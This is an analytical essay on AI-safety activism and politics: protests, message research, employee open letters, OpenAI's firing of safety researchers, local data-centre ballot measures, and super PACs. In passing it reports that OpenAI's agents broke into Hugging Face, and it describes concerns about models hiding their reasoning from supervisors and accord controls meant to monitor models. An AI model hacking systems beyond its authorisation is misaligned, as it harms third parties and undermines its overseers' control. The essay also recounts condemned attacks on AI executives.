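In 2025, the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a television producer turned campaigner, to run its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

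The strongest answer to Leicht is that he compares a popular movement with a period of calm that has already ended. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a campaign launched in early 2026, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI and that whichever constituencies organise will shape what it does. Industry groups and populist politicians will not wait for safety experts to perfect their proposals. In polling cited by Transformer, extinction already ranked last among people's concerns about AI, so newcomers to the movement could not displace it from the top. On this view, extinction needs a broad coalition to be discussed at all. McCoy wants the protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, concerns that he traces to a few unaccountable people having too much power.

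Supporters of a broad base point to the climate movement, which united campaigners against traffic fumes, oil investment and much else because they all wanted less warming. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, isn't sure that people worried about AI could agree on a shared goal. Her colleagues' article for Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes campaigns that win local victories, such as bans on police use of facial recognition, without joining together.

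Leicht's argument about capture is the more convincing one. The coalition that defeated the moratorium is the closest example of the alliance McCoy wants, and Senator Marsha Blackburn was willing at one point to accept a deal that protected children and musicians but left out catastrophic risk. PauseAI's own people disagree about whether recruits' concerns change after they join. Some expected people to join because of deepfakes or job losses and later become concerned about extinction, much as people who give up meat for the climate often come to care about animals. One organiser who had expected this stopped believing it after about a year with the international body. But Elmore's distinction between letter and spirit resolves much of the problem of shifting demands, because a movement that asks for proof of safety before release doesn't need to change its demands each time the relevant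 computing threshold moves.

### Which messages move people

Both sides make testable claims about what the public will respond to. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question presented four of the messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so a typical respondent saw each message three or four times, in different combinations.

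Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. Forcing people to choose between messages stops them from rating everything highly, but it only measures how strong the messages are relative to each other, so the least compelling of the 18 might still be quite compelling. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, and a single odd one about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

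In March 2026, Social Change Lab reported a stronger test from Britain. It preregistered the study, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms, and then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest of all. These results don't conflict with those of the American test, which had no environmental theme, and the two tests' results on extinction are consistent.

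The issues that worry people most may not be the ones they are most willing to act on. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), Social Change Lab found that people were most concerned about AI in warfare, and the network inferred that this issue was the most likely to bring them out in protest. However, environmental harms ranked highest on the trial's index of willingness to act, perhaps because people feel that they can do something about data centres but not about military drones.

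Saying they are willing to act also doesn't show that people will do so. Social Change Lab partly addressed this by offering participants a real petition for AI regulation, which over a quarter signed. That is a lot, but they were already at a screen with attention on them, and signing takes seconds. By comparison, the London march drew 300 people in a city of nine million.

These trials also measure how the average person responds, and PauseAI may not need the average person. Suppose a message about jobs persuades 10% of people to sign a petition and one in 10,000 to volunteer every week, while a message about extinction persuades 5% to sign and five in 10,000 to volunteer. The jobs message would do better in any trial, even though the extinction message would recruit five times as many volunteers. If all 3,467 participants had read the extinction message, fewer than two would have become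 volunteers, too few for the researchers to detect. So the results are good evidence about how to collect signatures or calls to a legislator, but weak evidence about how to find people who will run a local group.

Talking about extinction doesn't seem to harm other causes. In an experiment with more than 10,000 people, described in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, stories of future catastrophe didn't distract participants from present harms, which worried them more throughout. Who delivers the warning also matters. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes an earlier round of American research in which respondents heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. ControlAI has relied on much the same appeal with British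 parliamentarians, so it may need a different one for Republicans. Respondents backed the six policies they were asked about whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

### Whether radicals help moderates

Leicht fears guilt by association, while Elmore expects radicals to make moderates look reasonable. Sociologists call both radical flank effects, and the experimental evidence leans towards Elmore. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. When the radical group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more because it seemed less extreme by contrast. A radical agenda pursued by ordinary means did not have this effect. If that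 holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look more moderate, but its demand for a permanent ban would not.

A study of real protests suggests the same. Social Change Lab researchers and Simpson surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change is small, and because the survey had no comparison group that missed the news, something else that week could have caused it. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* lists the Climate Emergency Fund, which also funded Just Stop Oil's work, among Social Change Lab's later funders.

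Both studies concerned movements that most people had already heard of. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public can tell them apart, but doubts that the public can do so in AI. Few voters could explain how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, or how either differs from the Center for AI Safety. Blocking a road also differs from attacking a person. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s won white voters for the Democrats in nearby counties, while violent ones drove them away.

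### Threats and violence

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because a senior Stop AI member had allegedly made a threat. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. It said it had expelled him and warned the police that he might be a danger to AI company employees. PauseAI also condemned violence.

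Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a document in his bag with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within two days police arrested two more people, who reportedly had no connection with him, over shots fired at the house.

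Many people on social media cheered the attack, while people in AI safety were quick to denounce it. Transformer argued from this that the anger exists anyway, and that organised politics gives people something better to do with it. The climate movement has told the public for decades that lives are at stake and has produced few attacks on oil executives, which is a fair point against the idea that frightening messages reliably cause violence. But a man who really believes that a company is about to kill his family has a motive that few climate protesters have.

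The April suspect had found an organised group, and if the charges are true, that didn't stop him. But posting on a public server is a weak form of membership, closer to what Han calls mobilising than to what she calls organising. Stop AI's members had worked with the man they reported in November and knew him well enough to notice that he had changed.

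## Employees of AI companies as a pressure group

Employees of AI companies already have their employer's attention, which PauseAI's volunteers have to seek through street protests. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. A month earlier, after OpenAI's staff complained, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told them he did not plan to make a second $25 million donation to a political group.

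### Why a few hundred employees can matter

Few people can do a leading AI researcher's job, and one who resigns often takes her skills to a competitor. She also knows things that officials cannot easily learn, such as how an unreleased model behaves in tests. She may also have a lot of money at stake, since OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing share offerings that could be among the largest ever, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). An employee who owns shares risks her own money by calling for restrictions, which gives officials more reason to believe her. That reason is weaker if the restrictions would slow every developer equally, because they might protect the leading companies from new rivals.

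In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving, which gives their complaints time to work. Managers listen more carefully to people who could leave, but if leaving is very easy, the strongest critics go first instead of staying to complain.

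The threat of exit had one striking success in November 2023, when hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the board rehired Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive. He returned within days (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*). But these employees were not giving anything up for a principle. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and a planned sale of their shares was in doubt while Altman was gone. The episode is therefore weak evidence that staff could force a company to be more cautious.

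Others have left and publicly explained why. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His message got over 100 million views on X in a day, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which made the warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

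Hirschman also noticed that people cannot escape some harms by leaving the organisation that causes them. A researcher who fears extinction from AI will face the same danger after she resigns, so she has a good reason to stay and argue. The same reasoning also lets her justify keeping a well-paid job, and an outsider can't tell whether she stays to argue or for the pay.

### Pacing the Frontier

Most of the people who signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), meant to voice their concerns and stay in their jobs. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode helped organise the letter. Encode had sponsored both of California's frontier AI bills. The signatories wrote that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then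 outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

The employees who signed the open letter were not yet asking anyone to slow down, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably helped people with different views to sign. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

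The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it came out (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Notebookcheck counted 1,293 two days later, and Willison gave 1,324 in early August. The total had reached 1,386 when Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher, cited it on social media shortly before she lost her job. More than four-fifths of the 1,386 had signed by the end of the first day, which suggests that the organisers collected most of the names before publishing and that nobody had to be the first to sign in public.

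Wang guessed that the signatories were 8–10% of all staff at frontier AI companies, implying a total of about 14,000 to 17,000. The guess is rough, partly because it depends on which companies count as frontier. Staff of Microsoft and Mistral also signed, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

The organisers listed signatories' employers but did not give totals by company. Of the 20 people at the top of the list in late July, eight worked at Anthropic, four at Google, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company. Prominent people were listed first, so the top of the list is a poor guide to opinion among ordinary staff. Signing seems to have been fairly safe, since the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief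 research officer. The employees who had supported SB 1047 against their employers' position took a greater risk.

Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement" on the need for such tools, including the ability to slow AI development. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply.

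### What came after the letter

On the day the letter appeared, Altman said on a podcast that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

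The letter came before Amodei's essay, but it cannot have changed his mind, since he had signed it. Altman changed his tone for a different reason. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Coxon was also reacting to the breach when he resigned a few days before Amodei's essay. The breach could explain much of what employees and executives said that summer.

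The letter may still have made it easier for executives to speak. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A chief executive who proposes slowing down risks looking weak or self-serving, but the risk is smaller if his rivals' chief scientists have already publicly agreed that it may be necessary. Amodei's title also repeated the letter's language.

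The signatories were addressing the government of President Trump, who did not want to slow down. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, including Brockman for OpenAI.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

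- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. It sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

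The employees had asked for tools to help a government slow the whole industry, and none of the four layers would do that. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first proposal, and the wording on hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The accord therefore seems to have been influenced more by those incidents than by the letter.

### Brockman's second donation

OpenAI's staff had a more specific complaint about Brockman. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to election records cited by Gizmodo, and another $25 million to a group supporting Trump. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It opposes rules that it thinks would "unduly constrain" AI. Its largest funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen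 Horowitz and the firm's two founders.

The Brockmans had also pledged $25 million for 2026. Brockman told WIRED that a few politicians were supporting AI even though it was unpopular, and that he wanted to back them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. He called OpenAI's mission "bigger than companies". He and OpenAI both described the donations as personal.

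Some OpenAI employees were already uncomfortable by February. In May they had a tense meeting with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, and pressed the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, one of them told Transformer (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a blog post before the company published it, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In the post, OpenAI wrote that no outside political group spoke for it.

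Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how much the super PAC had distracted them, and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times obtained the message and published the story on 30 September, and Stan (2026) relays it in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

Bloomberg's report after the midterms, carried by NDTV Profit, dates the staff's objections to after the New York primary of 23 June, in which Leading the Future helped defeat Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law. The earlier reporting contradicts this, because Brockman had announced his decision nearly two weeks before the vote. Staff opposed the super PAC more openly after the primary. In July, according to Stan, some of them pledged over $200,000 in total to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

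In his message, Brockman mentioned employees' feelings just before saying that he had no plans to give more, which is unusually direct evidence that they mattered. But Leading the Future had expected the money by the end of March, so the money was already late when staff met Lehane. Brockman also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and a campaign called QuitGPT was urging customers to cancel their subscriptions over his support for Trump. Staff pressure was probably one of several reasons he did not plan to give more.

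It was also an easy concession, because it saved him $25 million and did not commit him or OpenAI to any policy. The super PAC could manage without the money, having raised nearly $76 million by the end of June, about a hundred times as much as the Guardrails Alliance (Center for Political Accountability, 2026). People who listed OpenAI as their employer had also given about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates who had written state AI bills, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Pho and Waldron observed in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (2026) that this put them on the same side as their employer's main competitor.

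OpenAI's blog post may have been more useful to its staff than the cancelled donation. Shantanu Jain, a researcher at the company, was pleased that staff could now show the post to congressional aides. However, the head of Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the super PAC Leading the Future, had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied this.

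### What limits employees' power

Companies can penalise criticism financially. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that the company had never done so and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause, according to Afisha Daily's *Глава OpenAI отказался отбирать акции у двух сотрудников*. OpenAI let people who had signed the old terms replace them. California's SB 53 now protects employees who report serious risks to managers or the authorities, but probably not those who discuss them with an outside researcher.

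OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. The three feared that new model designs would hide more of an AI system's reasoning from the people supervising it. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking secrets about such designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit that Open Philanthropy has helped to fund. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

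OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. The researchers denied leaking anything confidential and said nobody had told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to the press. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it cannot publish, but colleagues who don't know them have to guess what is safe to say. Korbak said some were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the three researchers' recommendations, including clear support for such conversations. thezvi replied in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would say this whether or not it was true, and that only actions that required some sacrifice could reassure people.

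Resignations can weaken the remaining critics. Suppose 30 people in a team of 100 are worried about safety and ten of them leave. If only one of the ten replacements is worried, the team has 21 worried people and the company can do as much work as before. Another company may also accept work that the first refuses. In early 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

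Finally, a company may endorse its employees' demand because doing so commits it to nothing. Suppose two AI companies are deciding whether to slow down. Each gets 4 if it races while the other slows, 3 if both slow, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows alone. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. A company in this position can sincerely ask the government to slow everyone, and AI companies give this reason for not slowing down alone. But a company that never wants to slow down can make the same request if it expects the government to refuse.

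Actions a company takes without waiting for its rivals are better evidence. In the autumn Anthropic gave staff from METR, a donor-funded group that tests AI models, much the same access to its systems as its own employees have. It told employees to share information with METR's staff, with some exceptions, including model architectures, the subject that had worried the three researchers at OpenAI. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and Redwood, though METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

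## Local opposition to data centres

People who live near a proposed data centre, a building full of computers on which companies train or run AI models, can oppose it through their local council, which can often refuse permission to build. Far more people have done this than have joined campaigns about AI risk. Residents don't have the power over the company that its employees have some of because they are hard to replace. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

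### Why neighbours organise so quickly

In Frederick County, Maryland, which has roughly 300,000 residents, opponents of a 2,615-acre data centre zone submitted 24,053 signatures in March 2026 to force a referendum. Officials accepted 21,029 of them, far more than the 15,611 required, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. By comparison, PauseAI's largest march, in London, drew about 300 people. Signing a petition is much easier than marching, but collecting 24,000 signatures takes a lot of organisation.

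Olson's reasoning explains much of the difference. Suppose a data centre would cost a household $20,000 through higher bills, noise and a lower house price, and that 300 active residents can raise the chance of stopping it by 30 percentage points. Each resident then adds a tenth of a point, which is worth $20 to her household. The citizen in the earlier example had five times as much at stake in a national AI law, but her expected gain from joining the campaign was only ten cents. Twenty dollars is still less than the $50 cost of an evening, so anger and concern for what the neighbours think must be part of why residents take part.

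Unlike people who campaign against extinction risk from AI, residents also know when they have won, because a council votes on a specific site on a set date.

Ohio provides a rough test of how much scale matters. Campaigners there wanted a constitutional amendment to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, and had from 26 March to 1 July 2026 to collect 413,487 valid signatures. The amendment did not qualify for the ballot. A lack of public sympathy probably wasn't the obstacle, since 71% of Ohioans polled in October favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Yet 21 local measures reached the November ballot, several with the same 25-megawatt limit.

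Conserve Ohio helped residents draft ten of the measures, according to The Post Millennial's *Voters deliver backlash against data centers, AI*, so each town could start from a text that lawyers had already worked on. Nick Owens, a lawyer, co-founded the group after a developer bought about 1,000 acres of farmland near his home.

### Upper Sandusky and Harwood

In 2025 Smartland Energy proposed a $900 million data centre in Upper Sandusky, a small city in Ohio. Angela Huffman, a resident who runs the advocacy group Farm Action, describes the local opposition in Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Residents filled public meetings and questioned the approval process until Smartland withdrew its request to rezone the land. The residents then worked with Conserve Ohio's lawyers on a city charter amendment to stop any other company from proposing a data centre above 25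 megawatts.

Officials first told the campaigners that they needed 155 valid signatures. On 3 August 2026 the campaigners submitted 301, of which officials accepted 192. The campaigners then learned that the charter required 212. With hours left before the deadline, they collected 50 more, of which officials accepted 37. The total of 229 put the measure on the ballot, and more than 76% of voters approved it.

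In September 2025 the council of Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, rezoned 320 acres of farmland for Applied Digital, a Texas company that hoped to employ 200 people there. Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI* quotes a resident, Michael Swartz, who said construction of the $3 billion data centre began 21 days after residents heard of it. The mayor, Blake Hankey, had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the company. He said he didn't regret signing, because otherwise neighbouring Fargo would almost certainly have got the data centre and Harwood would have received no tax from it.

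Swartz started a group called Voices of Harwood and paid for its organising and advertising himself. He needed 40 signatures to put a measure on the ballot and collected 91 in three days. The measure would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any future large project. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that voters rejected it by 325 to 105.

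*US midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that the local chamber of commerce matched the group's mailings one for one and warned of higher taxes. A councilman feared that Applied Digital would respond to the measure by taking its site, and the tax revenue, out of the city limits. Swartz also blamed the town's ballot wording, saying that "even I would've voted no".

By the time Harwood voted, residents were going to live beside a data centre whatever they decided, so the tax revenue was the main thing they could still lose. In Upper Sandusky the developer had already left, so residents could vote yes without losing anything they were counting on. The industry's one victory in November came in a town where building had started before opponents could organise. As Hankey's argument about Fargo shows, a town may also accept a project it would rather not have because, if the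 next town takes it instead, the first may get the traffic without the taxes.

### What the votes restrict

Newspapers often described all these measures as bans, but their scope varies a great deal.

| Place | What voters decided in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Granville, Hubbard and Urbana, Ohio | To ban all new data centres |
| Defiance, Sunbury and others, Ohio | To ban those using more than 25 megawatts |
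| A community in Kansas | To ban those using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, for ten years |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | To require a public vote on any project above $450 million at a former General Motors site |
| Boulder City, Nevada | Not to open a city-owned valley to data centres |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin (April) | To require a public vote on tax-funded development districts of $10 million or more |

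Redbud Consulting, whose figures Bloomberg used, counted 45 measures in the November votes and National Law Review counted 41, but both list Harwood as the only exception. This lopsided result overstates opposition across the country, because more than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and people start initiatives where they expect to win. Polls still point clearly to opposition. In a UMass Amherst poll, only 11% of Americans said they would support an AI data centre in their community, according to Whalen's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026).

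Opponents come from both parties. Owens was a Trump delegate at the 2024 Republican convention. A national poll before the election found that seven in ten Americans opposed new data centres, including a majority of Republicans, according to Fox Business' *Voters reject data center expansion across US* (2026).

The votes will mostly affect projects that have not yet started, because state law often protects a project that already has its permits. A National Law Review article for developers predicts that existing data centres will become more valuable as new ones become harder to build. A company that already owns plenty of computing capacity may therefore benefit from local opposition.

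Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, has tracked local opposition since 2023 through news reports, legal filings and social media. Between May 2024 and March 2025 it counted six projects that opponents had blocked and ten they had delayed, worth $64 billion in all, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). In the next three months it counted eight more blocked and nine delayed, worth $98 billion. Construction was booming, so disputes would have increased even if residents had been no more hostile. By early August 2026 S&P Global had counted more than 145 projects delayed or cancelled, and The Washington Post attributed the vast majority to public opposition.

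Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, by contrast, reports, without naming its source, that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Both counts could be right, because many towns pass a ban before any developer arrives or after one has its permits. Projects more often fail earlier, when a council refuses to rezone land or a company gives up, as Smartland did.

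State governments have done less than towns. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium, according to the government-relations firm MultiState. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres. By May 2026, legislators in at least 11 states had introduced bills for temporary bans. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, wants an immediate moratorium until the state has stricter rules.

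### Taxes, jobs and national capacity

Supporters of data centres think that towns are turning away money they badly need. A data centre brings in property tax without adding children to local schools, and building one can employ hundreds of people for several years. Supporters also think that the United States cannot lead in AI without enough computing power, and that every town that refuses a project makes it harder to provide. Trump has said that communities that reject data centres will become "backwards and poor", as Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association was more conciliatory. In its *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026), the group's energy director said that Ohio shouldn't "slam the door" on investment but that residents' frustration had real causes.

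How much a town gains from a data centre depends on the deal it makes. Amazon's planned $2 billion data centre in Sunbury could have received property tax breaks for more than 30 years. Most of the jobs are also temporary. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the legislature's audit commission reported in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that most of the industry's economic benefit comes from construction. A typical building there employs about 50 people once it is running.

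### Electricity and water

A new data centre can raise or lower household electricity bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre bought another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the grid could already supply them, the charge would fall to 8 cents. If the utility had to spend another $50 million a year on power stations and lines, and shared the cost among all its customers, the charge would rise to 12 cents.

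There is evidence that growing demand for electricity can hold prices down as well as push them up. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. But spare capacity is running out in some regions. PJM runs the grid for all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Virginia, and pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centres accounted for $9.3 billion, or 63%, of these payments for 2025–26. The Virginia commission estimated that a typical household served by the state's largest utility could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, after inflation.

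Residents' worries about bills are therefore reasonable, at least in PJM's area. However, the interest in keeping bills down is diffuse, even if it feels local. Blocking one project does little to protect a town from higher bills, because a data centre a hundred miles away on the same grid raises these payments just as much.

Data centres' water use is a small problem nationally but can be serious in a few places. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres directly in 2023, less than half of what the country's public water systems supply in a day. The power stations that served them consumed about 12 times as much. In Virginia, most data centres used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) reports that Meta's data centre in Newton County, Georgia, accounts for about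 a tenth of the county's daily water use. Whether a project threatens the local supply depends on how the company cools its computers and how much water the area has.

### Whether residents and AI safety groups can work together

Groups that want AI regulation quickly claimed the November election results as a victory. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the founder of the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours regulation, credits "the revolt against data centers" and voters' dislike of the technology industry. Local opposition appeals to AI safety groups because residents have the numbers and the support in both parties that these groups lack. Training the most capable models also takes enormous data centres, so making these harder to build might slow AI down. In December 2025, more than 200 organisations called for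 a national moratorium on building data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has also proposed banning superintelligence, backed the idea.

But many residents would be satisfied if the company built somewhere else or paid them enough. Owens said that developers would have to "come to the table and build them right", which is a demand for better terms. Such terms can be cheap, since paying 3,000 households $1,000 each would cost $3 million a year, a third of one per cent of what Smartland planned to spend in Upper Sandusky. Trump has already persuaded technology companies to pledge to cover their own electricity costs. The pledge made little visible difference in November, perhaps because voters didn't believe it, but they would find a monthly payment harder to dismiss.

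The best reply to this objection is that relocation becomes harder as more towns refuse. But if Tom's Hardware's figures are right, bans have so far delayed capacity equal to only about 6% of what companies expect to open by 2027. Companies are also adapting. The same article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, which is around the limit that many Ohio towns chose. Limits on a data centre's electricity use also don't require anyone to test the models it runs.

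Some people who worry about AI's dangers also think the campaigns mislead the public. Andy Masley, who has led an effective altruism group in Washington, argued in *The AI water issue is fake* (2025) that data centres use little water compared with other industries, and that alarming figures usually leave out this comparison. The national evidence mostly supports him. Safety groups rely on officials trusting their expertise, so repeating a claim that turns out to be wrong would hurt them more than it would hurt residents. The groups could still support complaints about bills and noise.

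Disclosure is the most promising shared goal for local opponents of data centres and AI safety groups. People in Harwood learned of their data centre three weeks before construction began. Journalists in The Dalles, Oregon, wanted to know how much water Google was using, and residents of South Memphis wanted to know how many generators were powering Elon Musk's data centre. Safety groups similarly want developers to publish their test results on dangerous models. A legislator could put all these duties in one bill, and neither side would have to adopt the other's beliefs. Safety groups risk their allies settling without them, as with Senator Blackburn's compromise in 2025. A company could offer to publish its water and electricity figures if legislators dropped the section on models, and most residents would have little reason to refuse.

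## The super PACs and New York's 12th District primary

Residents of Upper Sandusky could vote directly on a data centre, but Americans can influence federal AI law at the ballot box only by electing the people who will write it. In 2026 two rival networks of political committees, both relying heavily on money from the technology industry, spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence those elections. They spent the most on a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, which Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, lost by about four points. His opponents had hoped that other legislators would take his defeat as a warning, but few seem to have done so.

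### Fairshake's example

Cryptocurrency companies tried the strategy first, in 2024, through a super PAC called Fairshake. Its main funders were Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto firms Coinbase and Ripple. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and she came third. That autumn it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who also lost. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, the attack on Brown was a warning to other politicians not to cross the industry.

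In 1982, the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, analysed this kind of strategy. They asked why a chain store would cut its prices at a loss to ruin a new rival in one town, and concluded that doing so may scare off potential rivals in every other town. But this works only while those rivals think the store might fight every time, and once it lets one of them in, the others know that it sometimes gives way.

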